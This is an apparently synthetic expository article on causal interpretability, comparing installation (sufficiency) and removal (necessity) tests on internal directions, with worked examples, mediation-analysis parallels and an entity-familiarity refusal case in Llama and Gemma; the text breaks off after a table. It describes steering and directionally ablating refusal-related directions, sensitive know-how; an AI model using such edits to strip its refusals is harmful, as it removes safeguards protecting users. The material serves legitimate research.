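# Sufficiency and necessity tests in causal interpretability, and why they can disagree about the same internal direction

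## Directions inside a network and the two ways of testing them

Researchers in causal interpretability edit a neural network's internal state and record what changes, to learn how the network computes its outputs. Much of this work concerns single *directions*, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that seem to carry one piece of information, such as whether a film review is positive. Researchers have two main ways of testing whether a direction matters for some behaviour. To test sufficiency, they put the direction's value into a run where the behaviour is absent and see whether the behaviour appears. To test necessity, they take the value out of a run where the behaviour is present and see whether the behaviour disappears. The two tests can have opposite results for the same direction.

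A chat model will usually give LeBron James's date of birth, but will often decline to give one for Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions inside Google's Gemma 2 models that mark a name as known (the model gets at least two facts about it right) or unknown (it gets them all wrong). Researchers can test in two ways whether such a direction causes the model to decline. They can ask about LeBron James with the direction set to its value for Wilson Brown, and see whether the model now declines. They can also swap the two names, and see whether the model now makes up an answer about Wilson Brown. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, ran both kinds of experiment and found that they disagreed, in opposite ways in two models.

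### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The list of numbers it computes at any one point is an *activation*, written h below. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream is therefore the sum of everything that earlier parts of the network have added (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), and an edit to it can affect every later layer. The *site* is the layer and token at which someone reads or edits an activation. For the question about Wilson Brown, a natural site is the token "Brown" in a middle layer, because early layers combine the parts of the name at that token.

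A direction is a vector v of length one in the space of activations. The *projection* of an activation h on it, v·h, is the number you get by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A direction usually involves many neurons, so the projection may track something recognisable even when the values of individual neurons look meaningless.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. The usual kind computes w·h for a learned weight vector w and converts the result into a probability. A probe that works well shows that the information is present, but not that any later part of the network uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that readable representations may be "epiphenomenal", with no causal connection to the outputs.

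A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a score for every entry in the dictionary and sets scores below a threshold to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score a by that entry's vector d and adds the products, plus a constant, to approximate the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries. Each entry is called an *SAE latent*, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single recognisable thing.

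### How researchers find a direction

The simplest way to find a direction for a property is to take the mean activation at one site for inputs that have the property and for inputs that lack it, subtract one mean from the other, and scale the result to length one. Che and Li fitted directions for familiarity this way, using entities kept out of the later tests. Another option is to train a probe and use its weight vector as the direction.

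Each decoder vector in an SAE is a candidate direction, so researchers have to choose among them. Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones. After discarding latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, they looked for the latent whose lowest score across players, films, songs and cities was highest.

These methods choose a direction by how well it separates inputs. Others choose one by the effect of editing it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, include a method that adjusts a vector until adding it makes a set of example responses as probable as possible. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. This method starts from a hypothesis about what the network computes,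 then searches for directions along which swapping values between inputs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as copying activations between runs in a transformed set of coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for such coordinates with a network of two neurons. It outputs "true" when its neurons sum to more than 1.8, which happens only if both its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so neither neuron corresponds to either input. When the network runs on (0, 1) with the first neuron's value copied from a run on (1, 1), the neurons sum to about 1.54 and the output stays "false". The output would have become "true" if that neuron held the first input. Copying the value along the rotated direction that holds the first input brings the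 sum to about 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared several methods for finding a direction, using positive and negative film reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the probe weights were almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical). The direction from distributed alignment search had a similarity of about 0.87 to each. The effects of editing the directions differed more. In another model, Pythia-1.4b, swapping projections between opposite reviews scored 74% for the difference of means, 71% for the probe and 110% for distributed alignment search, on a measure of how far the output shifted. On sentences from real reviews, the scores fell to 28%, 31% and 47%. A random direction scored under 1% on both. Distributed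 alignment search chooses a direction for its effect, so a larger effect is unsurprising, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the method can overfit to a dataset and push activations away from ordinary values.

### The edits

The edit on which both tests rest sets the projection to a chosen value q:

h' = h + (q − v·h)v

The term in brackets is the difference between the target projection q and the current one, and the edit moves the activation by that amount along v. Because v has length one, the new projection is exactly q. The part of the activation at right angles to v does not change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the version where q is the projection from a run on another input. Che and Li also use the average projection of a class of inputs.

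*Steering* adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

h' = h + αv

The projection rises by α regardless of its starting value, so it can easily leave its *natural range*, the values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs. Ferrando and colleagues used α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector at those layers.

*Directional ablation* deletes the component along v:

h' = h − (v·h)v

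This is the setting formula with q = 0. Zero may be a value that no ordinary input produces. *Mean ablation* partly avoids this problem by using an average over a dataset. Along one direction, the formula is h' = h + (m − v·h)v, where m is the mean projection. Researchers also apply mean ablation to the whole activation, which changes every number in it and not only one projection.

To see the differences in a small example, let v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a familiar name gives the activation (4, 2), whose projection onto v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, and an unfamiliar name gives (3, 9), whose projection is 9. Suppose also that the mean projection over a dataset is 6.5.

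| Edit | Calculation | Edited activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, projection set to 9 | (4, 2) + 5v | (7, 6) | 9 |
| Unfamiliar name, projection set to 4 | (3, 9) − 5v | (0, 5) | 4 |
| Familiar name, steering with α = 20 | (4, 2) + 20v | (16, 18) | 24 |
| Unfamiliar name, directional ablation | (3, 9) − 9v | (−2.4, 1.8) | 0 |
| Unfamiliar name, mean ablation | (3, 9) − 2.5v | (1.5, 7) | 6.5 |

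In the first row, the familiar name now has the unfamiliar name's projection onto v, but its activation is (7, 6) rather than (3, 9) because the two names also differ at right angles to v, and the edit doesn't change that difference. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, activations can differ in many more directions at right angles to v.

SAE latents need one more step because the encoder vector used to measure a latent's score differs from the decoder vector used to change it. Che and Li found that, for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, adding one unit of the decoder vector raises the score by only about 0.28. To reach a requested score, they therefore divide the desired change by about 0.28 and add that many units of the decoder vector.

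### Installation and removal

Both tests start from a matched pair of inputs. The model shows the behaviour on the *target input* and does not show it, or shows it less often, on the *comparison input*. The *natural contrast* is the difference in behaviour between the two inputs when nothing is edited.

Some prompt pairs match closely. To study subject–verb agreement, Che and Li use openings such as "The nurse" and "The nurses" and measure how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are". Questions about a known and an unknown person match less closely, because two names differ in many ways besides familiarity. The pair also determines which information is tested. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" lets a researcher trace how the model handles the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence would show where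 the model stores the sentence's language.

*Installation* means running the comparison input with the direction set to its value on the target input. *Removal* means running the target input with the direction set to its value on the comparison input. Write Y(c, z) for the behaviour on input c when the projection is z. Let c₁ and z₁ be the target input and its own projection, and c₀ and z₀ the comparison input and its own projection. Then, averaging over all pairs:

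natural contrast = average of Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)

installation strength = average of Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀), divided by the natural contrast

removal strength = average of Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀), divided by the natural contrast

These are Che and Li's measures, though they call the first ratio the "sufficiency strength". Suppose a model declines to answer 80% of questions about unknown people and 20% of questions about known ones, a natural contrast of 60 percentage points. If installation raises the 20% to 50%, the strength of installation is 30/60, or 0.5. If removal lowers the 80% only to 74%, the strength of removal is 6/60, or 0.1. A strength exceeds 1 if the edit changes the rate by more than the natural contrast, and it is negative if the edit moves the rate in the wrong direction. The ratios mean little when the natural contrast is close to zero, so Che and Li run the tests only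 where the 95% interval for the contrast excludes zero.

The labels depend on which behaviour the researcher is studying. If that behaviour is answering rather than declining, the target and comparison inputs swap, and so do installation and removal.

### Other names and common substitutes

Heimersheim and Nanda call the target input "clean" and the comparison input "corrupted". *Denoising* copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and shows which are "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. *Noising* copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and shows which are "necessary to maintain" it. Neither denoising nor noising has to involve random noise. Installation is denoising along a single direction, and removal is noising along one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other, and they illustrate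 this with components that combine like AND and OR gates.

Many studies use steering to test sufficiency and ablation to test necessity. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explicitly interpret the two methods this way in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) applies the same interpretation to parts of a model that seem to produce emotional language, zeroing those parts to test necessity and adding emotion vectors to them to test sufficiency.

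Steering and ablation differ from installation and removal in how the direction's value is set. Installation takes the value from the target input, whereas in steering the researcher picks α, sometimes by searching for the most effective value. Wang and colleagues, for example, try a range of layers and strengths and keep the most effective combination. Removal uses the comparison input's value, whereas ablation uses zero. These differences matter when interpreting results such as those in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), where adding a familiarity direction at one layer of Gemma-4-12B moved the refusal rate from 0.24 to 1.00 on well-known entities and from 0.73 to 0.00 on unknown ones. This is good evidence that the direction can control refusal, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary refusal depends on the values the direction takes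 without intervention.

Some researchers are more cautious about what these edits establish. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering and directional ablation to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, but explicitly does not treat these tests as proof of causal mediation. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering a Qwen model from English towards Chinese produced a Chinese-character ratio of 0.994, against 0.027 for a random direction of the same size. Ablating the direction in early and middle layers left Chinese output near its baseline of 0.890, while ablation at layer 24 cut the ratio to 0.176. The authors interpret the drop as the model falling back to English, and decline to call the direction strictly necessary.

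### Sufficiency and necessity as matters of degree

"Sufficient" and "necessary" are used differently here than in logic, where if A is sufficient for B then B is necessary for A, and either relation holds fully or not at all. Tests here commonly give strengths such as 0.5 or 0.1, and each result holds only for a particular set of inputs, a particular site and a particular edit.

Installation changes one number in a run where other conditions already hold. The text is an English question about a basketball player, and the model's training has taught it to decline some questions. A direction that passes the test is sufficient *given those conditions*. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between them can locate the parts of a model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the parts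 that establish that the answer should be a country, because those behave alike in both runs.

Che and Li's results show how much the site of an intervention can matter. They studied a different behaviour, refusing because an instruction says to refuse, using one direction in Gemma 2 2B and 100 prompts. Replacing the projection onto that direction at a single layer and token with the average from prompts that the model answers lowered refusal by 6 percentage points. Setting the projection to zero at the same site lowered it by 5 points, so the choice of value made little difference. Directional ablation at every layer and token lowered it by 45 points. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments might therefore call the direction unimportant or essential, depending on where they intervened.

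Averages can also hide which inputs produced a result. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) scores every example as a pass or a fail on each test, and reports the share that pass each and the share that pass both. If half the examples pass each test, they could be the same half or opposite halves, which would suggest quite different things about the model. The experiment used 50 images of national flags and a question about the country's capital, with a plain grey image as the comparison input. When the researchers edited broader sets of directions for the capital, the share that passed both tests was close to the share that passed the necessity test, so nearly every example that passed on necessity also passed on sufficiency. However, pass-or-fail scoring counts an edit as having no effect even if it takes the output most of the way to a different answer. For exploratory work, Heimersheim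 and Nanda generally recommend continuous measures, such as the difference between the scores that a model gives to two possible answers.

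## Why the two tests measure different quantities

Installation and removal each create a run that mixes two inputs, but the mixtures differ, and a network's output on one doesn't determine its output on the other.

### Four runs and the interaction

To compare the tests, split the network's state at one layer into the direction and everything else, which the formulas below call the *rest*. The rest includes the part of the activation at right angles to the direction, and also the activations at all the other tokens. Write Y(rest, direction) for the behaviour, with 0 for values from the comparison input and 1 for values from the target input. There are four possible runs:

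| | Direction from comparison input | Direction from target input |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest from comparison input** | Y(0,0): unedited comparison run | Y(0,1): installation |
| **Rest from target input** | Y(1,0): removal | Y(1,1): unedited target run |

The natural contrast is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). The effects of the two edits are:

installation effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

removal effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

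Subtracting the first from the second gives:

removal effect − installation effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

The right-hand side is the *interaction*, which is how much more the direction matters when the rest of the state comes from the target input than when it comes from the comparison input. Dividing both sides by the natural contrast shows that removal strength minus installation strength equals the interaction as a fraction of that contrast. The two strengths are therefore equal if and only if the interaction is zero. Removal looks stronger when the interaction is positive, and installation looks stronger when it is negative.

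*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for whole transformer components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. The effect of noising a component equals the effect of denoising it plus an interaction term that has the four parts shown above.

The unedited runs determine only two of the four cells in the table. The other two are hybrid states that may not arise from any text. Che and Li caution that a value a feature takes on ordinary inputs can still produce an unnatural state when combined with the rest of the network's state. Knowing how the model behaves on both original inputs therefore does not limit how far apart the two tests' results can be.

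Both strengths are averages, so they can also agree by accident, for instance if the interaction is +0.4 for half the pairs and −0.4 for the other half. Calculating the interaction separately for each pair would reveal this.

### When the interaction is zero

Suppose the behaviour depends on the direction's value d and on one other quantity r in the network:

Y = a·d + b·r + c·d·r

In the four-part difference, the terms that contain only d or only r cancel, leaving c × (change in d) × (change in r). The interaction is therefore zero if the direction's value is the same on both inputs, if nothing else changes between them, or if the later layers never combine the two quantities in a way that makes c nonzero.

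Vaidyanathan and colleagues generalise this to any smooth function of the residual stream. They show that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three numbers: how far the component's output moves between the two inputs, how far the information that bypasses the component moves, and the maximum curvature of the later computation (how quickly its slopes change). If the later computation is linear, the tests agree however different the inputs are. They also agree if the later computation adds a function of the component's output to a function of the bypassing information, even if both functions are curved.

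These conditions suggest that the tests should agree when the inputs are closely matched, and the experiments support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each test and measured the correlation between the rankings. For subject–verb agreement, where the inputs differ by one word, the correlation was 0.996. In indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the comparison prompt only swapped the names, the correlation was 0.919. When it used three different names instead of repeating one, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

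Agreement between the tests thus depends partly on how researchers choose their inputs. Always choosing the closest possible pair would be a mistake, because a small change can hide parts of the mechanism. In the version with swapped names, ranking heads by the effect of removing them puts all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, outside the top 26. One of those heads ranks second when the comparison prompt has no repeated name.

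Simple test models can also mislead researchers about how often the tests agree. Researchers often check interpretability methods on transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into network weights. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such programs. Trained language models are not guaranteed to keep variables separate in this way.

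### The direction and everything else

A second identity connects the installation of a direction with the removal of everything else. Imagine running the target input, leaving the direction alone, and replacing all the rest of the state at that layer with values from the comparison input. The result is Y(0,1), the same hybrid run that installation uses. The effect of removing the rest is therefore Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), and:

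[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

Dividing by the natural contrast gives:

installation strength of the direction + removal strength of the rest = 1

The same argument applied to the other hybrid run, Y(1,0), shows that the direction's removal strength and the rest's installation strength also add up to 1. Both identities hold whether or not the interaction is zero.

Installing a direction therefore indirectly measures how much the model depends on everything else. If installation strength is 0.9, replacing everything except the direction would eliminate only 10% of the natural contrast. The installation strength does not measure the effect of changing the direction while everything else stays in place. Che and Li use the first identity when they describe one minus the installation strength as the share of the contrast that a feature does not carry.

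For the same reason, two other properties of a part of a network can be tested without new measurements. The part is *independent* if the behaviour survives when the rest of the network changes, which depends on Y(0,1), as sufficiency does. It is *complete* if the rest of the network cannot produce the behaviour without it, which depends on Y(1,0), as necessity does. The four scores can still differ when the part is a circuit spanning several layers, because patching the circuit lets the other components change in response, whereas patching the other components holds them fixed.

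Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements provide an example that uses groups of attention heads instead of a direction. They compared a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which earlier research had identified for indirect object identification, with the other 118 heads. They either let each group run on the target prompt or fixed it at its values from the comparison prompt. The table shows how the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changed. This preference is the difference between the two names' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities).

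| | Circuit fixed | Circuit running |
|---|---|---|
| **Other heads fixed** | −3.68 | −1.44 |
| **Other heads running** | −4.75 | 0 |

The contrast between fixing all the heads and letting them all run is 3.68. Restoring the circuit while the other heads stay fixed recovers 2.24 of this, a strength of 0.61. Fixing the other heads while the circuit runs causes a drop of 1.44, a strength of 0.39, and the two strengths add up to 1, as the identity requires. Fixing the circuit while the other heads run causes a drop of 4.75, a strength of 1.29. This exceeds 1 because the other heads push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is fixed, although they help it when the circuit is running.

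The removal strengths of the two groups, 1.29 and 0.39, add up to 1.68. In general, the removal strengths of a part and of everything else sum to 1 plus the interaction divided by the contrast. It is therefore risky to say that a direction with a removal strength of 0.6 "accounts for 60%" of a behaviour, since everything else might account for another 80% by the same measure.

### Additive, AND and OR cases

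Three simple cases show how the tests can agree or give opposite results. In each table, the behaviour is 0 on the comparison input and 1 on the target input.

If the direction and the rest make separate contributions that add together, the tests agree. Here the direction contributes 0.3 and the rest contributes 0.7:

| Additive | Direction 0 | Direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest 0** | 0 | 0.3 |
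| **Rest 1** | 0.7 | 1 |

Installation raises the behaviour from 0 to 0.3, and removal lowers it from 1 to 0.7. Both strengths are 0.3, and the interaction is zero.

If the behaviour requires both the direction and something else in the target state, the table is that of a logical AND:

| AND | Direction 0 | Direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest 0** | 0 | 0 |
| **Rest 1** | 0 | 1 |

Installing the direction does nothing because the other requirement is missing, so the installation strength is 0. Removing it eliminates the behaviour, so the removal strength is 1. The interaction is +1.

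If either the direction or the rest is enough to produce the behaviour, the table is that of a logical OR:

| OR | Direction 0 | Direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **Rest 1** | 1 | 1 |

In this case, installing the direction reproduces the behaviour in full, but removing it has no effect because the rest is still there and is enough to produce it. The sufficiency strength is 1, the necessity strength is 0, and the interaction is −1.

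Heimersheim and Nanda describe the AND and OR cases using two components, A and B, that feed a third component, C. In the OR case, restoring A or B alone brings the behaviour back. Corrupting A or B alone has no effect, but corrupting C breaks the behaviour. (The paper twice prints "denoising" in this passage where the logic requires "noising".) C passes both tests in both cases because it comes after the point where A and B combine.

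They also give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the two words together and raises the score for "Prize". When the comparison prompt consists of random words, the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary under the removal test, but only the neuron is sufficient under the installation test. Installing the head's output supplies "Nobel" but leaves a random word where "Peace" should be, so the neuron does not respond.

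Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also trying comparison prompts that change only one of the two words. Working through the circuit shows how much this matters for the head:

| Comparison prompt | Installation strength of the head | Removal strength of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 0 | 1 |
| A random word, then "Peace" | 1 | 1 |
| "Nobel", then a random word | 0 | 0 |

With the second prompt, "Peace" is already present, so supplying "Nobel" is enough. With the third, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so swapping its output changes nothing. The neuron has a strength of 1 on both tests for all three prompts. A researcher could therefore reach three different verdicts on the head even though the circuit and what the head does stay the same.

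### Sorting connections by their results on both tests

If a noising search tends to miss OR structures and a denoising search tends to miss AND structures, running both should help to tell them apart. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify edges, the connections between components. They build one circuit from the edges that matter when corrupted in a clean run, and another from those that matter when restored in a corrupted run. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates, where contributions sum.

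They checked the labels on GPT-2 small by deleting one or two edges that feed the same component and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed. For AND gates, deleting two edges changed the output about as much as deleting one. For OR gates, deleting one edge changed it very little. For ADDER gates, deleting two edges changed it considerably more than deleting one. The results match the three definitions, and the check is reasonable because the sorting procedure had not used deletions of pairs.

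The method also helps explain why searches based on noising can return different circuits each time. Suppose a search removes edges one by one and reaches an OR gate with two inputs. It can remove the first without changing the output, but must then keep the second. Which edge remains may depend only on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues found that circuits built with both tests varied less across random seeds. Removing these circuits also damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. Both kinds of circuit performed the task about equally well by themselves.

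The labels depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses. An edge with an installation strength of 0.3 and a removal strength of 0.6 would count as ADDER with a cutoff of 0.2 and as AND with a cutoff of 0.5. Chen and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which ADDER edges get the wrong label if one circuit is much larger than the other. They therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges. The proportions of the three gates still varied with the search algorithm, so they shouldn't be taken as facts about GPT-2 small.

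The sign of the interaction is not enough to identify a gate either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found some heads that resemble the simple cases. Installing one head that copies the correct name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294. This is close to an OR pattern, which backup components could produce. For heads that detect the repeated name, installation had almost no effect and removal had a clear effect. However, two heads that push the model towards the wrong name also had positive interactions, the same sign as an AND gate, even though installing them lowered the logit difference by about 0.8 and 1.6.

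Most work on circuits uses noising alone. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score a language model's answers during training), offers both tests but makes noising the default. A researcher who accepts that default would probably overlook, or at least underestimate, a component like the name-copying head.

### How the output scale can create a disagreement

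The tests can disagree even if the direction and the rest contribute independently inside the network, because the interaction depends on the scale used for the output. Suppose a model's probability of declining a question is the sigmoid of a logit x:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Let the direction add 6 to the logit when it changes from its comparison value to its target value, and let the rest also add 6. In logits, the direction supplies half of the total change of 12 in both tests, so both strengths are 0.5 from any starting point. In probabilities, the result depends on the baseline, which is the logit on the unedited comparison input:

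| Baseline logit | Probability, comparison run | Probability, either hybrid run | Probability, target run | Installation strength | Removal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

From a baseline of −4, either contribution brings the logit to 2, enough for a high probability of declining. Adding the second changes that probability little, so the table looks like OR. From −8, one contribution brings the logit only to −2, and the model needs both before it is likely to decline, so the table looks like AND. The direction is the same in both cases, and a different instruction at the start of the prompt could reverse the apparent result by shifting the baseline.

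Researchers measure many behaviours as rates, which are vulnerable to the same effect. Che and Li label each reply by whether the model gave a substantive answer, and a pass-or-fail label can exaggerate a small internal change or hide a large one. They used rates of this kind when they found opposite results for familiarity directions in Llama and Gemma, so the output scale may have contributed to those results.

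When a behaviour comes down to a choice between two tokens, calculating both strengths from the logit difference is a useful check. If the disagreement disappears on this scale, it came from the final conversion to probabilities. Otherwise it must have arisen earlier, for instance in a neuron that responds only to a combination of signals. Long replies usually have no single logit to use. Even when logits are available, the refusal rate is the better measure for someone who wants to know how often a chat model will decline, because that is what users experience.

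### Installation and removal in causal mediation analysis

Statisticians have studied the same two quantities in people. *Causal mediation analysis* asks how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) gives an example in which the treatment is a training programme for students, the mediator is whether they do more than three hours of homework a week, and the outcome is passing an exam. The programme encourages homework, but it also helps in other ways.

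For a language model, the treatment is the change from the comparison input to the target input, and the direction is the mediator. Three of Pearl's definitions then translate as follows:

total effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

natural direct effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

natural indirect effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

The total effect is the natural contrast. The natural direct effect changes the input but holds the mediator at its original value. The natural indirect effect keeps the original input but gives the mediator the value it would have had under the new one, so it is the installation effect. Removal is the total effect minus the natural direct effect:

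[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

In *The Mediation Formula* (2011), Pearl uses the indirect effect divided by the total effect to measure how far mediation was sufficient for the response, and one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect to measure how far it was necessary. His 2014 paper adds that the two measures are equal in models without interactions.

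The figures for the training programme give these pass rates:

| | Homework as it would be without the programme | Homework as it would be with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| **No programme** | 0.24 | 0.275 |
| **Programme** | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The programme raises the pass rate by 46 percentage points. Giving the extra homework to students outside the programme raises it by only 3.5 points, about 8% of the total effect. Keeping homework at its old level for students in the programme lowers their pass rate by 14 points, about 30% of the total effect. Removing the extra homework has a larger effect than adding it because homework helps more when combined with the programme.

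Which number to use depends on the decision. If students stopped doing the extra homework, 30% of the programme's benefit would be lost. The 8% figure is more useful for deciding whether to replace the programme with a cheaper scheme that only encourages homework, because it is the share of the benefit that scheme would achieve. Likewise, removal strength, not installation strength, is the relevant measure for someone who hopes to stop a model's behaviour by holding a direction at its comparison value.

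Terminology is a serious trap here, because researchers attach the name "natural indirect effect" to both tests:

| Formula | Name in this section | Pearl's name | Name used by Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | Installation effect | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | Removal effect | Total effect minus natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
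| Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Installation effect of the rest | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect |

The second convention is convenient because its indirect effect includes the interaction, so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Pearl objects that the indirect effect is then redundant and no longer describes the same change as the other two effects. Both conventions are consistent, but readers need to check which formula each paper uses before comparing results.

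Pearl's 2011 paper also contains an earlier version of the sigmoid problem. In his example, an outcome occurs when the sum of a direct contribution, a mediated contribution and some noise crosses a threshold. Mediation supplies one third of the effect on the underlying scale. With his coefficients and a baseline of −2 on that scale, the formulas give 0.28 for sufficiency and 0.39 for necessity. With a baseline of +2, they give 0.40 and 0.27. The gap is smaller than in the example with 6 logits because the direct and mediated contributions are only 0.5 and 0.25, and the sigmoid is nearly straight over such a short range.

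*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models. In medicine, estimating these effects requires assumptions because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. With a neural network, researchers can carry out all four runs. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in prompts such as "The nurse said that", measuring the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". They changed "nurse" to "man" and traced how much of the effect passed through individual neurons. For attention heads, they used longer sentences in which only a pronoun changed.

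Vaidyanathan and colleagues were surprised that the direct and indirect effects of the attention heads added up to roughly the total effect, because the model is so nonlinear. They show that this happens when installing a head's value produces the same change as removing it, which is also the condition for the two tests to agree. They attribute the result to the small difference between the inputs, which is a plausible but probably incomplete explanation. In their experiments on gender-bias prompts, the two tests' rankings of the heads had a correlation of only 0.603, though heads with effects close to zero can easily swap ranks.

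Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio, which may also have affected how additive their results looked. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio from about 0.14 to 13.1, a factor of about 94. If two parts of the network contributed equally on a logarithmic scale, each would multiply the ratio by about 9.7. Installing one of them would then produce only 9% of the total increase, while removing it would eliminate 91%. In the pronoun sentences, the ratio in GPT-2 small rose by only about 25% in total. Installing one of two equal contributors would then produce 47% of the increase and removing it would eliminate 53%, so the results would look almost additive. The effects of changing neurons individually in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing them all together. Vig and colleagues interpret this as neurons reinforcing one another. They report that their findings hold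 for other measures of bias, so the ratio is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it would exaggerate any reinforcement that exists.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that interactions can carry clinical information, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the same case for neural networks. Some statisticians treat interactions as a nuisance that gets in the way of a clean estimate. Calculating the interaction requires all four runs, so a single test is not enough, but researchers who have already run both tests on the same pairs of inputs have everything they need.

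## Entity familiarity: opposite disagreements in two models

Che and Li did all four runs for directions that mark whether a model knows the name in a question. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing a direction reproduced most of the difference between unknown and known names, while removing it eliminated very little of that difference. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a direction had a larger effect than installing it.

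### The behaviour and the pairs

The behaviour is declining to answer, which Che and Li call "knowledge abstention". A reply counts as abstention if it gives no substantive answer and instead expresses uncertainty, claims a lack of ability or access, refuses, or says that the person or thing doesn't exist. Wrong answers and hedged answers both count as answering. The questions come from a dataset that Ferrando and colleagues built from Wikidata, covering basketball players, films, cities and songs. A typical question is "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?"

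Ferrando and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. Che and Li had another language model, GPT-5.6-terra, sort the replies into six categories without knowing which edit had produced them. On 574 replies that two people had also labelled, it identified whether a reply declined with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 (the average of its accuracy on replies that decline and on replies that don't). The two methods gave different refusal rates for one set of replies from a steered model: 92.3% with phrase matching and 79.0% with the language model.

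Each pair contains two questions of the same type, one with an unknown name (the target input) and one with a known name. Llama has 400 pairs and Gemma has 148. Each model's familiarity direction is a difference of means at layer 15, taken at the last token of the name. The edits change the projection only at that site, and the model then generates up to 32 tokens with greedy decoding. Because the names in a pair are only loosely matched, the natural contrast may include effects that have little to do with familiarity.

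### The four runs

These are the numbers of questions that Llama declined to answer, out of 400:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Direction from known name | Direction from unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest from known name** | 120 (30.0%) | 280 (70.0%) |
| **Rest from unknown name** | 287 (71.8%) | 299 (74.8%) |

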